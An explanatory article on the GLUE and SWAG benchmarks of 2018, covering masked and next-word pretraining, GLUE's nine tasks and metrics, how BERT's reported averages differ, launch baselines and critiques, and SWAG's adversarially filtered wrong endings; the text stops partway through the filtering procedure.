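# GLUE and SWAG: what they measure, and what leaderboard comparisons of pretrained language models can show

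## What are GLUE and SWAG, and what are pretrained language models?

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations) are benchmarks for computer systems that process English text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare the scores of different systems. GLUE has nine tasks in which a system judges a single sentence or a pair of sentences. SWAG has one task, in which a system chooses the most likely next event from four options. Both appeared in 2018, when pretrained language models began to beat systems designed for a single task, and both became standard tests for comparing pretrained models.

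### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them. The models relevant to GLUE and SWAG are neural networks, which store what they have learned in millions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters slightly each time so that the right answers become more probable.

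Pretraining means training a model on large amounts of unlabelled text, which nobody has marked up with answers, before training it on any particular task. The model learns to predict words that have been hidden from it, so the text itself contains the answers. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as sentences from film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative.

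*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the model GPT, argues for pretraining on the grounds that raw text is plentiful while labelled data for any particular task are scarce. GLUE's smallest task has 634 training examples, which is very few to learn English from. Pretraining also takes far more computation than fine-tuning. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the paper on Google's model of that name, reports pretraining on 3.3 billion words for four days, using 16 specialised chips for the smaller version of the model and 64 for the larger. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single four-chip unit. It added one small layer of new parameters, which converts the network's output into one of the task's labels, and adjusted all the existing parameters too.

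### Predicting the next word and predicting a masked word

Two pretraining objectives dominated in 2018, and a four-word sentence from Devlin and colleagues, "my dog is hairy", is enough to show both.

Under the next-word objective the model reads from left to right and predicts each word from the words before it. Training raises the product

P(my) × P(dog | my) × P(is | my dog) × P(hairy | my dog is),

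where the vertical bar means "given". Every word in the text serves once as the target, and the model never has access to anything on the target's right. When the target is "dog", the only evidence is "my", and almost any noun could follow.

Under the masked-word objective a special marker takes the place of a word, and the model predicts the missing word from both sides. With "dog" hidden, the input is "my ___ is hairy", and training raises P(dog | my ___ is hairy). The words on the right now rule out most nouns. (Devlin and colleagues hide "hairy" in their own illustration, but the last word of a sentence has no right-hand context, so "dog" brings out the difference better.)

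The marker hides the target word at the input so that the model can't see the answer. These networks have many layers, and in each layer a word's representation absorbs information from the words it has access to. If a next-word model could look both ways, the representation of "my" would already contain traces of "dog" by the second layer, and predicting "dog" would become trivial. BERT's pretraining picks 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) at random as targets. It replaces 80% of those with the marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. It doesn't use the marker for every target because the marker never occurs during fine-tuning, and a model used only to markers would meet unfamiliar input there. Because BERT learns to predict only 15% of the tokens, while a next-word model learns to predict all of them, Devlin and colleagues found that it learned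 slightly more slowly.

The objectives go with two kinds of model. Encoders, such as BERT, read a whole text at once and use context from both sides of each word. Decoders, such as GPT, read from left to right and predict the next word. Both are versions of the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that represents each word as a weighted mixture of the representations of other words, an operation known as attention. The mixture can include every word in the text in an encoder, but only earlier words in a decoder. A decoder can therefore write text by repeatedly predicting a word and appending it, which is how the chatbots of 2026 work. Encoders suit tasks that involve judging an existing text, as all of GLUE's tasks do. *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's standard introduction to the field (2026), still presents the masked encoder as a second paradigm beside the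 left-to-right model.

### Natural language inference

Four of GLUE's nine tasks take the form of natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose premises are photo captions. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with an example hypothesis for each label.

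| Label | Relation to the premise | Example hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Definitely true if the premise is true | "There are animals outdoors." |
| Neutral | Might be true | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." |
| Contradiction | Definitely false if the premise is true | "The pets are sitting on a couch." |

The labels are less clear-cut than the table suggests. A sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts one reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic if both describe the same sinking, but the two are neutral if they describe different sinkings. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by having both sentences in a pair describe the same photographed scene. They also had four more workers label about 57,000 of the pairs, and kept a label only if at least three of the five votes agreed. About 2% of these pairs got no label, and all five votes agreed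 on 58%.

NLI attracted researchers because a system only has to pick one of three labels, which leaves understanding the sentences as the difficult part. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued that translation and dialogue test understanding together with other hard problems, such as producing well-formed output, so the cause of a failure is difficult to trace. Their corpus, MultiNLI, extended the method from captions to ten kinds of written and spoken English and later became one of GLUE's tasks.

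### Training, development and test sets, and hidden labels

Datasets like these usually have three parts: a training set that the model learns from, a labelled development set for choosing settings such as how long to train, and a test set held back for the final score. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs, and no caption appears in more than one part.

The development set lets researchers choose settings without using the test set. A researcher who tries twenty settings on the test set and reports the best result is partly reporting luck, since one of the twenty will happen to suit those particular questions. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a page from a course handbook, gives the general rule that a separate set is necessary whenever the experimenter might change something after the first test. Devlin and colleagues followed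 this rule on GLUE. For each task, they tried four learning rates (the size of the parameter adjustments) on the development set, then sent each of BERT's two versions to the test server once.

Where the test answers are public, this rule depends on researchers' good conduct. Potts, in *Methods and metrics*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, calls it an honour system and warns that a fixed test set encourages hill climbing, which means making one small change after another in pursuit of a higher score. A leaderboard with hidden labels relies less on trust. On the one described in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), anyone can download the test questions without the answers, run a system on them and upload its predictions to the benchmark's website, where a program compares them with the stored answers. The site then publishes a score for each task and an average, which determines the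 system's rank. Each user may submit at most twice a day, because an entrant with unlimited attempts could work out from the scores which changes suit the hidden answers.

GLUE's protection of its test labels is incomplete because only four of the nine tasks had labels that had never been public, and entrants still had to be trusted to some degree on the rest. Pretraining also weakens the protection, since a model trained on a great deal of text may have seen the test questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls this train-test overlap and argues that nobody can interpret a test score correctly without knowing its extent.

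### The models and benchmarks of 2018

ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) came out in February 2018 from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) describes how ELMo combines a model that predicts the next word with one that reads backwards and predicts the previous word. Each model has access to only one side of a word, and their outputs are joined at the end. The researchers froze ELMo's weights and fed its vectors (lists of numbers, one for each word in its context) as extra input into existing systems for six tasks, rather than turning ELMo itself into a question-answering or NLI system. Results improved on all six tasks.

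Results like these were hard to compare across laboratories. In March, Conneau and Kiela (2018) complained in *SentEval* that every group prepared the data in its own way and used its own classifiers and settings. Many of the datasets were small, so these minor differences could change the outcome. Their toolkit held everything constant except the model under test. The model converts each sentence into one vector, and SentEval trains a small standard classifier on those vectors. For a pair of sentences with vectors u and v, the classifier receives u, v, the absolute difference |u − v| and the element-by-element product u * v.

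That design excludes any method that reads two sentences together. In the example with the dogs, a model under SentEval has to compress the premise into a vector before it has access to the hypothesis, so it can't match "animals" in one sentence against "dogs" in the other. By 2018 the best NLI systems depended on this kind of matching. Wang and colleagues also objected to SentEval's choice of tasks, because many were variants of sentiment analysis and others were nearly solved. On one task, which sorts questions by type, the best system already scored 96.1%.

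Wang and colleagues, from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind, released GLUE in April 2018. GLUE can evaluate any system that takes in a sentence or a pair of sentences and returns a prediction, whatever its internal design. Most systems at the time were built for one task and handled unfamiliar text badly. To reward more general ability, the group included several tasks with little training data, on which a model would have to use knowledge learned elsewhere.

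One of GLUE's nine tasks is to decide whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing. Its source dataset includes the pair "The procedure is generally performed in the second or third trimester" and "The technique is used during the second and, occasionally, third trimester of pregnancy." The annotators marked the pair as a paraphrase, although only the second sentence describes third-trimester use as occasional.

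OpenAI's GPT (Generative Pre-trained Transformer) followed in June 2018. It is a decoder pretrained to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned separately for each task. For NLI, Radford and colleagues put the premise and hypothesis in one sequence with a separator between them, so the model could relate words in one to words in the other.

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, introduced SWAG in August. Its 113,000 questions come from captions to consecutive moments in videos. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She" and offers four endings. In the three wrong ones, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone to the sound of music, or watches dancers from the crowd. The right answer is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The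 first sentence doesn't entail this, so an NLI annotator would have to label it neutral. SWAG tests whether a system can tell which ending is likely, which here takes some knowledge of how pianists behave.

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) came last in the year's sequence, in October. Google's researchers pretrained this encoder on books and Wikipedia with the masked-word objective and a second task, predicting whether one passage really followed another. They then fine-tuned it on GLUE and SWAG. BERT's larger version answered 86.3% of SWAG's test questions correctly. The best system that Zellers and colleagues had tried two months earlier scored 59.2%, and five crowd workers voting together on a sample of 100 questions scored 88%.

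## What does GLUE measure, and how is its score calculated?

GLUE measures how well a system performs nine English tasks after learning from labelled examples of each, and its overall score is the unweighted average of the nine results. Wang and colleagues reused existing datasets that, in their view, the field had already accepted as challenging and interesting, and converted some of them so that every input is a single sentence or a pair of sentences. The system picks a label on eight of the tasks and returns a number on the ninth, STS-B.

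### The nine tasks

| Task | Ability tested | Source of the text | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Books and articles on linguistics | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two labels) | Telling positive from negative sentences | Film reviews | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
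| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Recognising that two sentences mean the same | News | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Recognising that two questions ask the same thing | The question-and-answer site Quora | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | Grading how similar two sentences are in meaning | Headlines, captions, NLI data | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
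| MNLI (MultiNLI) | Three-way natural language inference | Ten kinds of speech and writing | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on two test sections |
| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Deciding whether a sentence answers a question | Wikipedia | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Two-way natural language inference | News and Wikipedia | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI (Winograd NLI) | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Hand-written puzzles, with a test set from fiction | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

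The sizes are rounded, except WNLI's. Only CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI had test labels that had never been public. The datasets' creators shared those labels privately with Wang's group.

CoLA tests grammar more directly than the other eight GLUE tasks. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 example sentences from the linguistics literature and kept the published judgments of acceptability where possible. "The gardener planted roses in the garden" is acceptable, while "many evidence was provided" and "Usually, any lion is majestic" are not. They left out sentences that are odd only because of how the world works, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour", and violations of schoolroom rules, such as ending a sentence with a preposition. About half of the test sentences come from the same 17 publications as the training sentences and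 the rest come from six others, but GLUE reports a single score for all of them.

MNLI's test set also has two parts. The matched section contains the same kinds of text as the training set, and the mismatched section tests how well a model generalizes to kinds of text that the training set lacks. RTE combines data from four annual competitions. Some of these used three labels, so Wang and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment" to leave two labels across the whole dataset.

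### Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it misleads when one label is much more common than the other. In CoLA, 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable, so a system that always answered "acceptable" would be about 70% accurate without any grammatical ability.

Warstadt and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which depends on four counts. For CoLA, TP (true positives) is the number of acceptable sentences that the system accepts, and FN (false negatives) is the number it wrongly rejects. TN (true negatives) is the number of unacceptable sentences that it rejects, and FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly accepts. The coefficient is

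MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) equals 1 when every answer is right and −1 when every answer is wrong. Answers unrelated to the true labels score 0 on average, however unbalanced the labels are. As *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) points out, the formula uses all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), so a model can't score well by getting only the common label right. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it over accuracy and F1 for this reason.

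Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences, 700 of them acceptable. One system accepts every sentence. Another accepts 630 of the 700 acceptable sentences and rejects 150 of the 300 unacceptable ones.

| System | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every sentence | 70.0 | 82.4 | 0 |
| Accepts 630 of 700, rejects 150 of 300 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 44.2 |

For the first system the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. The second system has learned something about grammar, and although its accuracy is only eight points higher, its Matthews correlation is 44 points higher. CoLA scores therefore look low beside scores on the other GLUE tasks, and they rise a lot when a system improves. When five linguistics PhD students judged 200 CoLA sentences, their majority verdict matched the label on 87% of them, which corresponds to a Matthews correlation of only 71.3.

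MRPC and QQP are unbalanced too, but Wang and colleagues followed common practice for them and reported accuracy together with F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). F1 doesn't count true negatives, so it doesn't penalise a bias towards "yes" in the way the Matthews correlation does. Paraphrases make up 68% of MRPC, and at that rate a system that answered "yes" to every pair would get an accuracy of 68 and an F1 of 81. Five of the six systems that Wang and colleagues trained on MRPC alone had accuracies between 68.5 and 69.3 and F1 scores between 79 and 81, so they barely improved on always answering "yes".

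STS-B needs a different measure because its answers are numbers. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the system's numbers and the human ratings follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how similarly they rank the sentence pairs.

### Turning questions and pronouns into sentence pairs

Wang and colleagues adapted QNLI and WNLI from other kinds of task. QNLI comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and finds the answer to a question about it. For QNLI, they paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph, and the system has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer.

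Most such pairs would be easy, because the sentence with the answer usually shares the most words with the question. The group therefore measured how similar each sentence was to the question by averaging word vectors. They kept every pair in which the most similar sentence was the wrong one, and added an equal number in which the right sentence was the most similar but another came a close second. In an invented example, for the question "In what year did the bridge open?" a system might have to reject "The bridge did open to great excitement" and accept "Trains first crossed it in 1890". Systems no longer have to mark the exact answer, but word overlap is a much less reliable clue. Wang and colleagues later replaced their first release of QNLI because a flaw let systems solve it as an easier task.

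WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences written to defeat simple statistical methods. Each contains an ambiguous pronoun, and a single word or phrase elsewhere in the sentence determines what the pronoun refers to. In the invented example "Maria did better than Ruth in the race because she had trained all winter", a system taking the original challenge must decide who "she" is. WNLI replaces the pronoun with each candidate, and the system must decide whether the result follows from the original sentence. "Maria had trained all winter" is therefore labeled entailment and "Ruth had trained all winter" is not. If "better" becomes "worse", the two labels swap.

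That swap causes errors on WNLI's development set because some of its hypotheses also appear in the training set. A model that has memorised "Maria had trained all winter" as entailed by the "better" version will get the "worse" version wrong. Wang and colleagues call the development set adversarial, though this was accidental. Two of their systems scored 9.9% on it, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

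About 65% of the labels in WNLI's test set are "not entailment", whereas the training labels are evenly split. A system that always gives this answer gets 95 of the 146 test questions right, or 65.1%. None of the launch systems beat that figure, so Wang and colleagues replaced their predictions with the constant answer and reported 65.1 for all of them. BERT's larger version also scores 65.1. In May 2019, Nangia and Bowman reported in *Human vs. Muppet* that no system on the leaderboard had yet beaten 65.1%, although crowd workers found the task one of the easiest of the nine. They attributed this to the small training set and the lack of simple cues, and disagreed with researchers who had excused poor scores by calling the task broken.

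WNLI and QNLI treat each pair as a separate question, although the tasks they were converted from let a system compare the candidates. A WNLI score therefore cannot be converted into a score on the Winograd challenge. Some later gains on WNLI and QNLI came from letting systems compare the candidates again rather than from better pretraining.

### The formula and a worked example

The GLUE score is an average of averages. Each task's metrics, multiplied by 100, are averaged first, and then the nine task scores are averaged with equal weight:

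GLUE score = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₉) / 9,

where Sₜ is the mean of the metrics for task t. For CoLA, Sₜ is just the Matthews correlation, while for QQP it is the mean of accuracy and F1.

The average depends on the rule used to calculate it. For BERT's larger version, Devlin and colleagues report 80.5 on the official leaderboard and 82.1 in their own table of results, both from the same test predictions. The middle columns below use the complete set of metrics that Nangia and Bowman published.

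| Task | BERT-Large's test metrics | Score under the official rule | Entered in the BERT paper's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | Accuracy 85.4, F1 89.3 | 87.35 | 89.3 |
| QQP | Accuracy 89.3, F1 72.1 | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| STS-B | Pearson 87.6, Spearman 86.5 | 87.05 | 86.5 |
| MNLI | Matched 86.7, mismatched 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.7 and 85.9 |
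| QNLI | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| RTE | 70.1 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | Left out |
| Sum | | 724.7 | 738.7 |
| Sum divided by nine | | 80.5 | 82.1 |

Both columns have nine entries because the BERT paper omits WNLI but counts MNLI's two sections separately. Leaving out WNLI raises the official average from 80.5 to 82.5. Using a single metric for each of MRPC, QQP and STS-B then lowers it to 81.6, mostly because QQP's F1 is far below its accuracy. Counting MNLI's two sections separately raises it to 82.1.

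Devlin and colleagues note under their table that its average differs from the official score and that they excluded "the problematic WNLI set". A reader who missed the note and compared BERT's 82.1 with another model's leaderboard score would give BERT 1.6 extra points that come only from the different averaging rule. The choice of rule also changes the gap between models. GPT has 72.8 on the leaderboard and 75.1 in the BERT paper's table, so BERT leads by 7.7 points on the leaderboard and 7.0 in the table.

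GLUE weights its tasks equally, so WNLI's 146 test questions count as much as QQP's 391,000. One more right answer on WNLI adds 0.08 to the GLUE score, while one more on QQP adds almost nothing. The mixture of metrics also gives some tasks more influence than others. BERT-Large scored 80.5, compared with 70.0 for the best system at GLUE's launch. CoLA contributed 3.0 of those 10.5 extra points, more than any other task, because BERT raised the Matthews correlation from 33.6 to 60.5. SST-2 contributed only 0.5, since the older system's accuracy there was already 90.4 out of 100.

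### The launch baselines

Wang and colleagues tested methods available in 2018 as baselines for GLUE. Their basic system was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. Its input was GloVe, a set of pretrained vectors with one fixed vector per word. In some versions they replaced GloVe with ELMo or added vectors from a system trained to translate English into German (CoVe). In others they added attention, which let the network match words across the two sentences of a pair. They trained every version both as a separate network for each task and as one shared network with a small classifier for each task. They also tested five existing models that turn a sentence into a single vector.

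The table gives a selection. Its last column shows performance on the diagnostic set, extra questions that don't count towards the GLUE score.

| System | GLUE score | Diagnostic set (R₃ × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the GloVe word vectors | 58.9 | 9 |
| BiLSTM, separate networks | 63.9 | 21 |
| BiLSTM, shared network | 64.2 | 20 |
| GenSen, the best of the five sentence-vector models | 66.2 | 20 |
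| BiLSTM with attention and ELMo, separate networks | 66.5 | 28 |
| BiLSTM with attention and ELMo, shared network | 70.0 | 22 |

The system in the first row averages word vectors, so it has no information about word order and treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as identical. Its Matthews correlation on CoLA was 0.0, but it still scored 58.9 overall, partly because every system received 65.1 on WNLI. That score is effectively the bottom of the scale, and the launch record of 70.0 was only about 11 points above it. Wang and colleagues presented an earlier version of the results at a workshop in November 2018. That version used the flawed first release of QNLI and had a best score of 69.0.

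Wang and colleagues concluded that sharing a network across tasks helped systems that used attention or ELMo. For the best design, sharing raised the average score by 3.5 points, from 66.5 to 70.0, but 2.1 of those points came from STS-B, where correlations rose from about 54 with separate networks to about 73 with a shared one. On CoLA the shared network did slightly worse. A different training method can thus raise the average largely by fixing poor performance on one task.

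The order was different on the development sets, where the eventual winner averaged 67.3 and a plain BiLSTM with ELMo and a separate network for each task averaged 68.7. The main reason was WNLI's adversarial development set, on which the winner scored 22.5 and the other system 56.3. That difference accounts for 3.8 points of GLUE score, more than the 1.4-point gap between their averages.

### The diagnostic set

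The features of language covered by the main tasks depend largely on what their source texts happened to contain. To examine particular abilities more closely, Wang and colleagues wrote a separate set of NLI examples. They took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and edited each one in two ways to make a pair of very similar sentences whose relationship depended on a chosen feature of language. They labelled each of the 550 pairs twice, once with each sentence as the premise, to produce 1,100 examples.

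One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The first sentence doesn't entail the second, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. The second entails the first. A system that only checks whether the sentences share words would give the same answer both ways. Each example has tags for the features it involves, in four broad groups: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world. The hummingbird pair has tags for quantifiers and double negation.

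Entrants don't train on this set. The website runs the system's MNLI predictions against it and scores them with R₃, the three-label version of the Matthews correlation. *SSG2* (2023), a paper on image segmentation that uses the same measure, gives the general formula:

R₃ = (c × s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²)).

Here s is the number of examples and c is the number of right answers. For each label k, tₖ is the number of examples with that true label and pₖ is the number of times the system chooses it. Each sum runs over the three labels. Entailment is the right answer for 42% of the diagnostic examples, but a system that always chose it would get no credit, because the numerator would be zero. If all three labels were equally common and a system chose them equally often, an R₃ of 0.28 would mean about 52% of answers were right, and 0.80 would mean about 87%.

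Those two values are the best system's score at launch and the average score of six language-processing researchers, who each answered a sample of 100 examples. The gap is very large, though the human figure comes from a small sample and from experts. Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the hypotheses of existing NLI datasets, to test whether a model could guess the answers without the premise. These classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic set, close to chance for three labels.

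Most systems did well on sentences with "all", where the word itself is a strong clue. They did badly where the direction of an inference reverses. For example, "I have a pet squirrel" entails "I have a pet", but "I have no pets" entails "I have no pet squirrels". Systems with attention detected when one sentence was a shortened or more general form of the other and treated this as a sign of entailment, even where "no" had reversed the direction.

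The systems also ranked differently on the diagnostic set than on GLUE. The design with the best GLUE score, 70.0, got 0.22 on the diagnostic set, while the same design with a separate network for each task got 0.28 but scored only 66.5 on GLUE. Networks trained on one task at a time did better on the diagnostic set in five of Wang and colleagues' six comparisons. They suggest that training on the other tasks interfered with what the shared networks learned from MNLI. They warn against treating the diagnostic score as a measure of general performance, because they picked its examples by hand, and against comparing scores across categories.

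### Does the average measure general language understanding?

Wang and colleagues claimed less for GLUE than its full name, General Language Understanding Evaluation, suggests. They designed it so that a good score "should require a model to share substantial knowledge" across the tasks, and predicted that models trained separately for each task, without outside knowledge, would fall behind on the tasks with little training data.

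The prediction was correct, though the sharing took a different form from the one the GLUE baselines explored. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, so the copies started from the same pretrained parameters and shared nothing else. This approach scored 80.5, against 63.9 for separate BiLSTMs that started with only pretrained word vectors. The gap in GLUE scores showed that one round of pretraining could help on many tasks.

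The scores also depend heavily on how much labelled data each task supplies. MNLI and RTE both test inference, and crowd workers did about equally well on them, but BERT-Large's accuracy was 16.2 points higher on MNLI, which has more than 150 times as many training examples. Nangia and Bowman tested the effect by fine-tuning the same pretrained BERT-Large model on smaller samples. Its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 75.8 with at most 5,000 examples per task, to 70.7 with at most 1,000, and to 68.5 with at most 500, which is below the record at GLUE's launch. A person who understands English doesn't need hundreds of thousands of examples to recognise a duplicate question, so the GLUE score partly measures skill acquired in fine-tuning.

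Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to GLUE's choice of tasks on grounds of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If GLUE tested general understanding, they argue, its makers would have derived the tasks from a theory of what understanding involves, rather than from what was available and what interested researchers at the time. The tasks don't systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, and the gaps include pragmatics (how context shapes what a speaker means) and negation. All of the text is English. The tasks also mix knowledge of a language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit. In conversation, understanding also involves a model of the other person's state of mind, which they say no text-only test can examine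 thoroughly.

Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. GLUE's diagnostic set has categories for negation and double negation, and they describe NLI as a format that can test anything from grammar to pragmatic reasoning. But the diagnostic set does not affect a system's rank, so a system could fail its negation examples and still rank first. On task selection, they largely concede the point. They say they reused existing datasets because researchers already agreed that these were interesting. They chose tasks that varied in subject, size and difficulty, and did not base the selection on a theory of language.

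Raji and colleagues also quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who in 2012 criticized averaging over "metrics that have the same range, but not the same meaning". Wagstaff was writing about datasets on irises and mushrooms, but the criticism applies well to CoLA, which is scored by Matthews correlation, and SST-2, which is scored by accuracy. A ten-point gain means something different on each metric, but the two gains count equally in the GLUE formula.

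The objection applies most strongly to the word "general". Raji and colleagues accept that a collection like GLUE can show a model's ability to generalise across the tasks it includes, and the BERT result supports that claim. BERT's average of 80.5 is good evidence that its pretraining helps with many short English classification tasks, given enough labelled examples, but weak evidence about conversation, long documents or other languages, which none of the nine tasks includes. By July 2019 the top GLUE score had passed Nangia and Bowman's estimate of human performance, yet *SuperGLUE* (2019), the paper on the benchmark's successor by many of GLUE's creators, says there was still "substantial scope for improvement towards GLUE's high-level goals".

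## What does SWAG measure, and how were its wrong answers made?

SWAG measures how often a system picks the right continuation of a video caption from four options. A language model wrote the wrong answers. Zellers and colleagues put most of their effort into choosing which of these to use, because otherwise a system could answer the questions by telling machine-written text from human-written text, without knowing anything about the events.

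### The task

Each question has a complete sentence s, a noun phrase n that opens the next sentence, and four verb phrases v₁ to v₄ that could finish it. Potts, in *Analysis methods in NLP*, another set of Stanford slides, uses this question as an example:

| Part of the question | Text |
|---|---|
| Sentence | He is throwing darts at a target. |
| Start of the next sentence | Another man |
| Right ending | throws a dart at the target board |
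| Wrong ending | comes running in and shoots an arrow at a target |
| Wrong ending | is shown on the side of men |
| Wrong ending | throws darts at a disk |

A person can quickly reject the ending with the arrow, and "is shown on the side of men" barely means anything. "Throws darts at a disk" is harder to reject, because a dartboard is a disk and the ending's only flaw is its clumsy wording.

A system usually gives each ending its own score, f(s, n, vᵢ), and answers with the highest. In training, the scores become probabilities,

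Pᵢ = exp(f(s, n, vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(s, n, vⱼ)),

and the parameters change so that the right ending's probability rises.

Zellers and colleagues tested whether skill at ordinary NLI would be enough to answer SWAG questions. They used a version of ESIM, an NLI system that matches words across two sentences, that had been trained on SNLI. For each SWAG ending, ESIM produced probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction, and a small classifier learned to choose an ending from those probabilities. The classifier was right 36.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It gave entailment a weight of 0.59 and neutral a weight of 0.46, so an ending that the first sentence merely allowed counted almost as much as one it guaranteed. ESIM trained on SWAG itself, with ELMo's vectors as input, scored 59.2%.

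### Where the captions came from

SWAG takes its captions from two collections. ActivityNet Captions, introduced in *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017), describes 20,000 YouTube videos of people doing things such as gymnastics or playing the guitar. The videos last three minutes on average, and each has about 3.65 sentences tied to particular stretches of time. The Large Scale Movie Description Challenge (LSMDC) covers films. Rohrbach, Torabi and colleagues built it mostly from audio descriptions, which narrate films for visually impaired people, and added some film scripts (*Movie Description*, 2016). They found that the narration describes what is on screen more exactly than scripts do, because scripts are written before filming.

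Because of these sources, SWAG has more action verbs, such as "pull" and "hit", than SNLI, whose photo captions more often use "sit" and "wear". Many SWAG questions are about "someone" because LSMDC replaces every character's name with that word.

Zellers and colleagues took pairs of consecutive captions and used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to split the later caption into its noun phrase and verb phrase. The verb phrase became the real ending. They dropped very short sentences and those with rare words. LSMDC's captions run through a whole film, so consecutive captions can describe events far apart in time. For this reason, they also dropped pairs more than 25 seconds apart.

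SWAG has 113,557 questions, 51,439 from ActivityNet and 62,118 from LSMDC. Its Hugging Face dataset card, *Situations With Adversarial Generations*, lists 73,546 for training, 20,006 for development and 20,005 for testing. The test answers are hidden, and entrants sent predictions to a leaderboard run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *DeBERTaV3* (2021), a paper on a later encoder, still included SWAG among its tests. Ai2 announced that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025 and accept no more submissions.

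### Why a language model wrote the wrong endings

People asked to write wrong answers tend to leave annotation artefacts, patterns that give away the right answer. On SNLI, fastText, a simple program that treats a text as a collection of words and short phrases, picks the right label for 67.0% of pairs from the hypothesis alone. Always choosing the most common label is right for 34.3%.

Zellers and colleagues used a language model to generate many wrong endings to choose from. The model was an LSTM, the kind of word-by-word network that GLUE's baselines also used. They pretrained it on pairs of sentences from books, then trained it further on the video captions. It produced 1,023 different endings for each context (the sentence s plus the noun phrase n). They trained five copies on different portions of the captions, so that no copy wrote endings for a context whose real ending it had seen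 in training.

Zellers and colleagues found that these endings tended to use words that suited the topic but often made little physical sense, which made them suitable wrong answers for SWAG. But a language model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, tends to differ between text it generated and text a person wrote. The group avoided beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence overall, because its output is unusually predictable and therefore easy to spot. They also tried selecting endings by simple rules based on perplexity, but found that systems could still exploit the result.

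### Adversarial filtering, step by step

Their solution was adversarial filtering, which repeatedly replaces wrong endings that a classifier spots easily with ones that fool it. Each context starts with nine of its 1,023 generated endings in use and the other 1,014 in reserve. The procedure then runs in rounds:

1. A program splits the contexts at random, putting 80% in a temporary training part and 20% in a temporary test part. These have nothing to do with SWAG's final splits.
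2. A classifier trains on the 80%, learning to give real endings higher scores than generated ones.
3. The classifier scores the endings in the other 20%. A generated ending is "easy" if its score is lower than the real ending's.
4. For each context in the 20%, the program removes two easy endings and brings in two from the reserve that score higher than the ones they replace.
5. The next round begins with a new random split and a newly trained classifier.

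The procedure replaces endings only in the held-out 20% because a classifier can memorise its training examples. If the classifier can tell that an ending was generated in a context it hasn't seen, the ending must share some general pattern with other generated endings, and the procedure is meant to remove such patterns.

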